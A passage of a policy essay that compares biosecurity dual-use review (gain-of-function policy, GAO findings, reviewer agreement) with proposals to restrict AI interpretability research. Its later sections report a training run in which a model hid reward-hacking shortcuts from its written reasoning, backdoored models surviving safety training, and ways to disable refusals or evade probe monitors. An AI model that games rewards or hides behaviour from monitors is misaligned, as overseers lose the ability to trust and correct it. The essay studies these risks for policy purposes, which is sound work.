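If the new information was decisive, the board had voted in December without enough evidence. If the board abandoned redaction because nobody could carry it out, it might have done so however dangerous the papers were. Both factors probably played a part. Even with the new information, six of the 18 voting members would not endorse releasing Fouchier's results.

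Reviewers who first see research when it is ready for publication have few good options. The viruses already existed, so the board's recommendation could not change any risk of their escape. Removing the details would also have hidden them from people monitoring wild birds, who needed to know which mutations to look for. Someone reviewing the proposals could have asked for a safer design or settled in advance who would receive the full results. Under the first federal policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), released the day before the board announced its reversal, agencies had to check projects they were funding or considering.

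But a committee that reviews a proposal knows less, so it has to predict the results as well as judge them. The NSABB had complete manuscripts in December and still changed its mind within four months. Rules for interpretability research would involve the same choice between a late review with good information and an early one that depends on forecasts.

### Four referrals since 2018

GAO found that by July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for the pandemic review HHS adopted at the end of 2017. Three went forward after researchers modified them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the reviewers concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question, but recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

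NIH officials also told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents listed in the DURC policies. The four referrals came under the separate pandemic review, so dividing four by this number would not give a referral rate. The 200 to 300 came under the list-based rules because of the agents they used, and many may have had no prospect of producing a listed effect.

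The number of referrals may be small because few researchers want to do such experiments, because NIH failed to recognise some of them, or because researchers changed their plans to avoid the review. The NIH institute that screens most of this work lets applicants choose between going to the department, removing the part that needs its review, and submitting a new proposal. A researcher who removes the risky part has responded as policymakers would hope, but is not counted among the four referrals.

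Even complete figures would not show how much harm the reviews prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. If, for illustration, each of the four projects had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster without review, there would still be a 99.6 per cent chance that none of them caused one. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that reviewers are doing their job well.

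People also disagree about whether this kind of research has already caused a disaster. In the literature it examined, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from the research. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed didn't identify one either, although one of those seven thought COVID-19 could have come from a laboratory accident. The eighth said such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

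HHS could make its reviewers easier to judge by publishing more about their work. Its agencies reported the outcomes of their DURC reviews to the White House in December 2024 but did not publish them. GAO recommended that HHS publish review outcomes, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk projects, leaving out anything too sensitive. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. Publishing this information would at least let outsiders see whether reviewers make substantial changes to experiments or mostly approve what they receive. FDA officials told GAO that their agency had not refused any pathogen project because of its risks, but that is hard to interpret without knowing what researchers proposed.

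### How much research meets the criteria?

Published papers offer another way to test the rules. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers, for titles and abstracts containing "gain of function". They wanted to know how many of these papers described research that met the seven DURC criteria, the effects listed in 2012.

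A program first sorted the papers by vocabulary. Nearly three-quarters used words associated with human biology, such as "cancer" or "embryo", and never mentioned a microbe. These were mostly about mutations in human genes, so the team set them aside. People then checked the titles of the rest, using software that picked out the organisms and diseases, and read the abstract or full paper when a title looked relevant.

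| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| "Gain of function" in the title or abstract, after removing duplicates and very short abstracts | 20,099 |
| Not set aside as purely human biology | 5,346 |
| Apparently about dangerous gain of function | 145 |
| Experiments, rather than reviews or commentary | 86 |
| Experiments on something other than drug resistance | 39 |
| Judged to meet at least one of the seven criteria | 15 |

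Fifteen papers out of 20,099 is less than 0.1 per cent. Banning all "gain-of-function research" would mostly stop work on cancer, the brain and inherited disease.

The count of 15 is uncertain, however. It leaves out experiments on drug resistance, even though resistance to a useful medicine is one of the seven criteria. Most of those experiments studied resistance that had arisen naturally, but five did not. Two of the five exposed a hybrid virus to antiviral drugs to produce resistant mutants, much like the hypothetical flu team in the previous section. Counting such work would raise the total, but a strict reading of the federal condition about serious consequences for society could lower it. Godbold and colleagues also give two lists of the 15 papers that don't quite match.

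The search also doesn't reveal how much dangerous research exists, because many researchers never use the phrase "gain of function". Godbold and colleagues knew of 62 papers, from earlier work on screening synthetic DNA, in which scientists had moved a gene from one microbe into another species and given the recipient some ability associated with disease. They think most of these papers meet the criteria, but only 12 mention gain of function in the title or abstract. Neither the presence nor the absence of the label is therefore a good guide to whether research is dangerous, which is a reason for caution about exempting AI research because researchers call it interpretability.

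None of the viruses or bacteria used in the 15 papers was a select agent, so the 2012 list would not have covered any of those experiments. It is less clear whether it should have covered them. Some involved serious human viruses, such as HIV and hepatitis C, while others gave a bacterial gene to a laboratory microbe that originally posed little danger.

### Would two reviewers agree?

Godbold and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether experts classify the same research the same way. They gave 22 virus papers to three reviewers, each with at least 15 years of experience in biodefence or virology. All three agreed that nine papers met the criteria and that six did not. They disagreed on the other seven, almost a third of the papers.

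On average, any two of the three reviewers agreed on about 79 per cent of the papers, compared with about 51 per cent if they had guessed at random, saying yes as often as the group did overall. A researcher with a borderline project could still easily get a different answer from a different reviewer.

Real disagreement is probably greater, because the reviewers did not form their opinions independently. The most experienced reviewer wrote an assessment of each paper first, and the other two then indicated whether they agreed. All three were also judging finished papers, whereas a funding agency has to judge a proposal before the experiment is done. One poxvirus study appears twice in the published table, with a 3–0 verdict in one row and a 2–1 verdict in the other. This could be a clerical error, or the rows could refer to different parts of the study.

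The first reviewer's comments suggest why some papers divided the group. In one experiment, scientists had moved a component of a very deadly virus into a much milder one. The reviewer compared the result with the milder virus and thought it could be much worse. In another, scientists had moved genes from a virulent strain into a harmless one. The reviewer compared that result with the virulent strain and saw no reason to expect it to be worse. The other reviewers did not all agree in either case. The criteria refer to making an agent more harmful but don't specify what to compare the new organism with. A rule about capability gains in AI would have to specify whether to compare a model with its previous version or with the best model already available.

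Other evidence suggests that institutions would disagree too. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the 2024 policy (*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025). Some said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Others predicted that two institutions would read the same rules very differently. The policy never took effect, so the workshop recorded only what participants expected.

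When NIH tried to apply the 2025 executive order, it suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better HIV and tuberculosis treatment. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director then flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The order might cover about 40 awards or more than 200, depending on how officials read a single definition.

No study seems to have tested the system's consistency in the obvious way, by giving the same proposals to several committees working independently. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS develop standard terms to make its department-level reviews more consistent, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. The 2026 policy allows but does not require the White House and other agencies to compare a sample of decisions across funding agencies.

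### What have the rules cost?

The 2025 suspensions are the clearest evidence of harm to research. NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) allowed no exceptions for projects that met the order's definition. These included many tuberculosis projects, among them a range of basic research on the bacterium, according to Treatment Action Group. By early September 2026, some of these projects had lost more than a year.

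The burden of routine review is much harder to estimate than the effects of a sudden halt under a vague definition. Participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop complained that nobody would fund the administrative work, and feared that some research would move to places with weaker rules. These predictions were reasonable, since the participants would have had to run the system, but they had no data on hours spent or projects moved.

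Some avoidance is desirable. Work on the tuberculosis bacterium requires an expensive high-containment laboratory, and the bacterium takes 18 to 54 hours to double. Many researchers therefore put its genes into a harmless relative that doubles in 2 to 5 hours and forms a visible colony in three days instead of three weeks. The containment requirement encourages them to use this safer organism.

The seven criteria complicate this arrangement because moving a disease gene into a harmless bacterium can count as making that bacterium more harmful. Godbold and colleagues classify some of these tuberculosis experiments as dangerous gain of function, although the scientists chose the method partly to avoid handling the dangerous organism. A reviewer can still approve such work by finding that it could not seriously harm society, but a reviewer who considers only whether the bacterium became more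 harmful would discourage a safer way of doing the research.

Godbold and colleagues think uncertainty about the rules is probably making scientists reluctant to propose useful studies of how germs spread and cause disease. They may well be right, but nobody counts the proposals that researchers decide not to write, and there seem to be no good figures on delays or lost collaborations either. Officials could collect some of this data with little effort by asking institutions how long each review took and whether the applicant went ahead.

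The value of the lost work is also uncertain. Seven of GAO's eight experts said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report that such research is a very small fraction of biology. Restricting only that fraction might therefore do modest harm to research overall, but the suspended tuberculosis projects are a reason to doubt that officials will keep to it.

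### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The government presents its new policy as a correction to years of lax supervision. In an HHS press release, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the policy would replace "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". NIH director Jay Bhattacharya stressed that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that research with extraordinary risks would get the closest scrutiny. Some practitioners also supported the policy. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), said it highlighted the importance of careful oversight and transparency.

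Critics doubt that the safeguards are clear. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but finds the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous and the penalties high. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thinks the policy is intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease (reprinted by the Society of Environmental Journalists).

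Marc Lipsitch worries that the new policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive. His concern is harder to dismiss as a defence of scientists' freedom because he has supported government oversight. In 2024 he gave the previous policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the guidance it replaced (Zimmer and Mueller 2024, *New York Times*). He also cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Uncertainty about how agencies will apply the new policy gives people who fear a laboratory-made pandemic as much reason for concern as people who fear losing a grant.

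The government has answered such complaints with a single standard, which spares researchers from having to work out which of two overlapping systems applies to them. But reviewers at hundreds of institutions still have to make the remaining judgements, which are no less subjective than before.

The ITPRB could gradually bring those judgements closer together if it explained how it classified difficult cases. The policy requires it to publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information, but does not require it to give reasons. Lipsitch similarly complained that, even under the policy he graded A minus, the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research it evaluated.

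## What harm could interpretability research do?

The 2026 life-science policy defines harm by seven outcomes, such as defeating a vaccine or making a germ more transmissible. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Any harm from an interpretability paper comes from what people later do with its findings. People could use them to make models more capable, remove a model's safeguards, or train models in a way that breaks the monitors that overseers depend on.

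Making AI more capable is harmful only if AI is becoming powerful faster than people can make it safe, which is the fear behind the proposed restrictions. Most developers would consider more capable AI to be progress. Disabled safeguards and ineffective monitors are easier to recognise as harms, whether or not one supports a ban.

### Making models more capable

An engineer who understands a mechanism can learn from it what a new design has to be able to do. The best-known case began with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and an induction head is one that handles repetition. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again, the head finds what followed "Captain" last time and makes "Okafor" more likely. The researchers argued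 that such heads may explain much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models carry a running summary of the text instead. Doubling the length only slightly more than doubles their work, but early versions were worse at language. In December 2022 the designers of H3, a new state-space model, suggested a reason. They had tested existing designs on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that the models did poorly at recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with one another. H3 had components for doing both. Hyena, a sequence model from 2023, built on H3 and drew on the induction-head research.

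*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) mentions two capability papers that cited this research as a core motivation, which the researchers who wrote them confirmed. Interpretability therefore helped people trying to build better models, but it is harder to say how much. State-space models already existed, and researchers were already trying to make them match attention. They got a diagnosis and a test from the induction-head work, but they might have found both a little later by trial and error.

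Sceptics pointed out in 2023 that no design inspired in this way had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That objection is weaker now, because a later design called Mamba adapted parts of H3, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, combine a newer version of Mamba with attention. Still, research on induction heads contributed only a small part of that line of work.

Claims of larger gains depend on what counts as interpretability. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which outperformed its competitors because its developers had worked out how model size should grow with computing power. This is a poor example of harm from interpretability, because the developers worked it out by training many models and comparing the results, which doesn't require looking inside a model.

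In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that study concerned attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The researchers examined model internals, although Potts accepts that some of the analysis may have been informal and partly intuitive. Anyone who wants an exemption broad enough to cover such work also has to take its capability gains into account.

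More recent projects use interpretability signals directly in training, which makes the gain easier to measure. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking them is slow and expensive because a capable model has to search the web for evidence. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a large set of answers from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and those grades became part of Gemma's training reward.

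The complete system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. Grading an answer with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as asking Gemini. The 58 points break down as follows:

- 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place;
- 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the text more accurate; and
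- 13 came from the corrections fixing the errors themselves.

Training explains only part of this. The original Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when probes flagged its errors and its own corrections were inserted into the text. The probes learned what to flag from Gemini and its web searches. Interpretability contributed mainly by making that knowledge cheap enough to use throughout training and afterwards.

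The fall in cost could matter well beyond reducing hallucinations, which few people would object to. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a score, works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Prasad and colleagues present their probes as a way to score open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer. If the method works as well on other tasks, developers could use it to train models for a much wider range of work.

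In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use interpretability at an earlier stage, to predict what a set of training examples will teach a model. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers look for features that appear more often in the preferred answers, and a person then decides which of these the model should learn. For example, the preferred answers may be more accurate but also more flattering. To discourage flattery, developers can replace the usual reward *r* with *r* − *λs*, where *s* measures how flattering the answer is and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

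They tested the approach by adding examples of unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, to 5 per cent of the training data for a small Llama model. Correcting the reward substantially reduced the traits. So did adding an instruction during training that asked for the trait, so that the model would not learn it as a general habit. This second method is much simpler and doesn't need access to model internals. Interpretability contributes more to finding the problem in the data than to fixing it.

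### Weakening safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has a model's weights can use knowledge of its internals to disable those refusals. This risk is the closest parallel to the mousepox paper. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers could use a published finding to do this. For other models, the danger comes from the developer's staff or from people who steal the weights.

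It is less clear how much interpretability adds to this danger, because refusals are easily weakened without it. Bhalla and colleagues found that training a model on Dolci, a widely used public dataset of preferred and rejected answers, unintentionally made it less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers discovered the problem with interpretability tools and used the same approach to strengthen the safeguards. A ban on studying refusals would therefore hinder repairs as well as attacks, and people with the weights could still weaken a model in other ways.

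### Spoiling the monitors

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. If a monitor lowers the score whenever it detects cheating, the model can raise it again by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, and training may produce whichever is easier to learn. The monitor might then stop raising alarms while the cheating continues, leaving overseers worse off than if they had used the monitor only to observe the model.

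*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

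Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), also reports that features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and those that the written reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who relied on that reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

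In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The finding concerned written reasoning. A plan may be harder to hide inside the model, because the model needs certain activations to carry out the plan even if it never writes the plan down. But a probe detects a particular pattern in those activations, and training could change the pattern without changing the behaviour.

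To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues had their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text during training. The new model therefore could not earn a higher reward by rearranging its own activations, but it could still have learned to write text that misled the copy. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* reports that the probe remained usable as a monitor after training.

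That result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly small model and one kind of error. Hallucinations are mostly mistakes, whereas overseers worry most about deliberate deception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that addressing deception and power-seeking will require seeing inside models much more clearly than people can now. If a deception probe stopped working after training, the loss would be serious, particularly if nobody noticed. Critics of training on interpretability signals expect any such signal to degrade eventually. Goodfire nevertheless hopes to use interpretability to guide what models learn at every step of training, so more evidence should arrive soon.

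Publishing a monitor makes it easier for others to train models against it. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that organisations will train against public tests for deception until their models pass but remain deceptive in ways the tests do not cover, so they recommend keeping some tests private. They also expect future models to read about the methods people use to study them, since no filter on training data or web access is likely to be perfect.

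A probe for reward hacking becomes less reliable when a laboratory makes the probe's output part of the training score, which it may do months after the interpretability project has ended. If the laboratory uses the probe only to alert its staff, the probe should keep working about as well as before, at least until the model changes.

### Does interpretability favour the defenders?

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, draws on biosecurity in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) to argue that interpretability can have harmful uses and still do more good than harm. He observes that scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to develop a vaccine have certainly created a threat but may never get the vaccine, and a small change to the virus might defeat any vaccine they do get. Protective equipment, better ventilation and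 vaccines against whole families of viruses carry much less risk, because nobody has to create a new virus to develop them. Hobbhahn thinks many kinds of interpretability resemble these safer measures.

The argument is mainly that overseers can use interpretability findings sooner than developers can, and need them more. If a new tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its overseers can switch it off at once, but a developer still has to turn the same information into a better model. Overseers can also apply the tools to existing models and to models in training, before release. Hobbhahn thinks that people can't make AI systems safe without understanding them in detail, whereas developers can make them more capable by trial and error.

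History supports the claim that capability research has little need for interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan note that most capability advances have come from broad insights and trial and error, and they find very few that interpretability made possible beyond the two papers inspired by induction heads. The claim that defenders get a head start now looks weaker, because Prasad and colleagues went from detecting hallucinations to training a better model within a single project. AI agents that can design and run experiments would make that step even easier and shorten the head start.

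Some interpretability research also resembles making a virus to test a vaccine. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 is an example. A small model that puts chocolate in every recipe is harmless, but repeating the exercise with a very capable model and a more dangerous motive might put people at risk.

Hobbhahn also made exceptions, including Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. Hobbhahn thought someone might build on this study to make models learn faster, but that publishing it was still right. Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that any such effect would probably follow "a pretty indirect and diffuse trajectory" and would be extremely hard to predict. Nanda thought work on toy networks was especially unlikely to advance the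 strongest models.

The induction-head case fits Nanda's description fairly well, since the research passed through several other teams and designs before it reached a commercial model. *Features as Rewards* does not fit it, because the project's purpose was to improve the model. Basic research may have only a small, diffuse effect on capabilities, while using interpretability in training has a direct and measurable effect.

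Mckernon and Shovelain, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, are more worried about capability gains. They worry most about a model that can both explain its own neurons and write code, because it might use the explanations to improve itself rapidly. They therefore consider tools for human readers much safer than tools for AI systems, and research on a model's values safer than research on its plans. When they wrote, GPT-4 had already described neurons in the much older GPT-2. Models now routinely describe neurons, and nobody seems to have reported one improving itself this way. This is only limited reassurance, because most automated descriptions cover what a neuron responds to, not how to improve the network.

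Another reason for pessimism is that far more people are trying to make models stronger than to make them safe, so more of them will look for a profitable use of any new finding. But people trying to make models stronger also have many other ways to make progress. An interpretability result might save them a few weeks while giving overseers something they could not get otherwise. Counting the papers that use interpretability for each purpose would not show which side benefits more, because one architecture that saves a great deal of computing power could matter more than hundreds of papers with no practical effect.

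### The 2023 debate over publishing

By 2023 Hobbhahn had become more cautious. He and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer to whether researchers should publish interpretability work, and that work with high potential to advance AI capabilities should at first be shared only with trusted people. They expected the danger to grow as the field succeeded, because tools that explain more would help developers as well as safety researchers. If they are right, interpretability work has led to few capability gains so far only because its tools were still poor.

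Researchers who were asked about publishing interpretability work disagreed widely. One, named only as Lucius, thought that proper oversight would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also design far better models. Another, Richard, thought that publishing almost all of this work was plainly good and that the field had much bigger problems. Stephen Casper argued that making a network more interpretable usually makes it less capable, and that if a project is too dangerous to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

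Casper's trade-off does not always hold. Hobbhahn and Chan mention a change to language models that made them easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance, and Cammarata later found that ordinary improvements to an image model also made its neurons clearer. Nor do safety and capability benefits always rise together. Learning that a model has recognised a test is very useful to an auditor but does little to help a developer build a stronger model.

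Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked types of research by risk, with foundational insights at the top because these can lead to new architectures. They thought that detection methods such as probes carried less risk, and that finding another circuit of a familiar kind carried very little. Three years later, Prasad and colleagues used probes as a training reward. Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking was reasonable at the time, but techniques can acquire new uses, which would be a problem for any list of these harms.

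Nanda suggested that researchers ask whether each result would directly help someone improve a model without adding to anyone's understanding of how models work. The induction-head research would have passed this test easily, since it explained a great deal and was only later used in new architectures. *Features as Rewards* might fail, because a developer can use its probes to get a better model without learning much about how the model works. Yet its purpose was to make a model more truthful. Nanda had already said in 2023 that this type of work was likely to improve both capability and safety, and wanted researchers to try it anyway, partly to find out whether it would break the interpretability tools.

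## Could a list separate permitted from restricted interpretability research?

The 2012 life-science policy was easy to apply because it came with a list of 15 agents. Several groups have since adapted the biological categories to AI, and a draft treaty contains the beginnings of a list for AI research, but neither the adaptations nor the treaty has a category for interpretability.

### Adapting the biological categories to AI

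In 2023 Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote a language-model counterpart for each of the seven effects that the US biosecurity board had listed in 2007. They matched making a germ more harmful with persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks. They matched disrupting a vaccine with outpacing society's defences, such as fact-checking and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text). The counterpart to changing which species a germ infects was widening the range of people who can misuse a model, because models were getting cheaper to copy and adapt.

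Some of these pairs match only loosely. For example, a germ's host is its victim, but the people who gain access to a cheap model are potential attackers. A bigger problem for sorting research is that each counterpart describes what language models in general can do, not what a particular experiment might produce. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore apply the DURC label to language-model research as a whole. They don't want to prohibit it, and their recommendations mostly concern models and their training data. The seven counterparts would do little to help a reviewer distinguish between two interpretability proposals.

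They do give drafters a useful warning about wording. They think the board's guidelines had little lasting effect on science partly because the guidelines asked for scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard researchers could hardly apply.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, looked at AI models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. For each outcome in the 2024 US policy, they named abilities that would help someone reach it. For example, one outcome is a germ that standard tests miss. The matching ability is designing a gene that works like a dangerous one but has a different sequence, so that companies screening DNA orders don't recognise it. Only one of their examples, producing virus variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and validated by 2025.

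Pannu and colleagues would test models for these abilities instead of testing what the models can do with listed pathogens. They accept that lists draw clear lines, and would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms. But lists adapt badly to new technology and can make people less watchful for new dangers. The abilities are still only headings, and different evaluators will reach different answers unless someone turns each one into a standard test with a threshold set in advance.

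This adaptation works fairly well because the final harm is still biological, usually an outbreak. But it can't separate good uses from bad ones. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies to stick to a flu protein. The same model could help someone make a virus stick better to human cells.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) instead sort pathogen data into five tiers by how much each type is expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities if someone trains a model on it. A similar scheme for interpretability might grade the products of research, ranking a catalogue of the features behind a model's refusals above a catalogue of the features for French grammar.

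The closest existing scheme to a classification of AI research projects comes from Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. It covers research on AI systems that deceive and borrows the four levels that biologists use for laboratory safety. Evaluators score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- how many of five ethical principles its misuse could violate;
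- how severe the harm could be;
- whether anyone could undo it;
- how many people it could affect; and
- whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable people.

The highest score sets the level, and the researchers' intentions don't count. Level 1 requires little beyond ordinary research ethics and documentation. From level 3 upwards, a team that creates a deceptive ability must also develop ways to detect and counter it. At level 4, all teams must notify the authorities and undergo outside security audits.

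Starace and colleagues tried the scheme on eight published studies. They assigned level 1 to an agent that bluffs in a version of Liar's Poker and level 3 to a well-known safety experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Hubinger's team had trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, then found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The team meant the experiment as a warning, but this did not lower its level because the method could also help someone build such a model.

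In borderline cases, the two scorers each relied on a criterion that was not in the scheme, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". The severity score excludes likelihood by design, which may be why both scorers considered it anyway. Most interpretability research would fall outside the scheme because it doesn't involve building a deceptive system, and none of the five dimensions measures whether a project makes AI more capable.

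### What the draft treaty would restrict

MIRI's draft treaty addresses capability directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research that materially advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Article VIII lists four types:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to develop it;
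- decentralised training methods that would let developers avoid monitored facilities or the treaty's limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips; and
- better designs for AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

A division of the treaty's technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning they prevent it. Article VIII doesn't assign any of the four types to either class. The division could later change which activities are restricted and which of those are prohibited. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the scope of restricted research immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the approval of the treaty's governing council. A legal project might therefore become prohibited before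 it finished, and the prohibition would also cover publishing and teaching its results.

Article IV bans training models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and may use only techniques on a whitelist, while smaller runs are unrestricted. According to Scher and colleagues, 10²² operations take about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The technical body may authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe.

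That exception would give interpretability only limited protection. A safety evaluation usually measures what a model does, and officials would have to decide whether a study of its internals also qualifies. More importantly, the exception belongs to the article on training, so it can relax the computing limits, but Article VIII has no matching exception for safety research. Suppose a laboratory wants a natural language autoencoder for a very capable existing model. Building one requires training modified copies of that model, so the work counts as "post-training", which the treaty caps at 10²³ operations. The laboratory might get permission to exceed the cap and still have to show that its research was not restricted.

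Neither article mentions interpretability, nor did Article VIII in an earlier draft. The earlier wording was broader and restricted any improvement, however small, to the methods for creating frontier models (the most advanced ones) that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Finding the faulty training data behind Claude's unexpected Russian replies might have counted, because it helped the developer improve how it made the model. Under the November wording, a repair like that would almost certainly be too small to count, though the treaty doesn't define "significantly" or "dramatically".

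Scher acknowledged in an online discussion of the draft that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) later catalogued 28 ways to check whether countries were obeying research restrictions, but left open what those restrictions should cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) favours narrow restrictions on research that increases general AI capabilities, but also leaves their exact scope to others. Supporters of a ban have so far worked out much more about how to enforce restrictions than about what to restrict.

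One reader in the online discussion suggested banning any system that still works well when other researchers apply it to a different domain. This is a reasonable test for general-purpose AI, but it would wrongly ban many interpretability tools. Researchers want probe-training methods to work on many models and properties, and that doesn't make the probe itself a capable AI.

### Do the seven biological outcomes carry over?

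The table below pairs each of the seven outcomes in the 2026 life-science policy with its closest counterpart in research on model internals. The pairings are illustrative and do not come from any existing policy.

| Biological outcome | Nearest counterpart for model internals | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | Finding and strengthening the features behind a harmful ability, such as writing malware | Partial |
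| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine | Finding and disabling the mechanism behind a model's refusals | Close |
| Making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect | Making bad behaviour survive safety training or escape monitors | Close |
| Making an agent more stable, transmissible or easier to disseminate | Shrinking a dangerous model so that it runs on ordinary computers | Partial |
| Changing which species or tissues it infects | Making a method of disabling one model's safeguards work on others | Forced |
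| Making a population more susceptible | Using a model's internal picture of its users to manipulate them | Forced |
| Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | Restoring a dangerous ability that developers had removed | Close |
| None | Making models more capable in general, or cheaper to build | No biological counterpart |

The closest pairs involve research that could show someone how to defeat a defence people rely on, such as a vaccine or a model's refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites as an example of dual use a published analysis that may reveal the internal mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The two defences differ in that a vaccine protects the person exposed to a germ, whereas refusals are part of the model itself.

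Resistance to treatment also has a close counterpart. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, the treatment was safety training. The bad behaviour survived it, and one form of the training even taught the models to hide the behaviour better. On detection, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that attackers who know which features a monitor watches might write inputs that don't activate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that people could use interpretability tools to make models better at deception.

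Recreating an extinct germ resembles undoing "unlearning", in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Scher notes that unlearning is not yet robust. A study of where the supposedly removed knowledge remains could help developers remove it completely, or help someone else recover it. The parallel is imperfect because an extinct germ no longer exists in nature, while knowledge removed from one model usually survives in textbooks and other models.

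The two partial matches are less convincing. Strengthening the features that help a model write malware is not clearly harmful in the way that making a virus deadlier is, because those features probably also help the model analyse malware. Shrinking a model is the nearest equivalent to making a germ spread more easily, since model weights are already easy to copy and the computing power needed to run a powerful model often limits its spread. But unlike a model, a germ spreads by itself.

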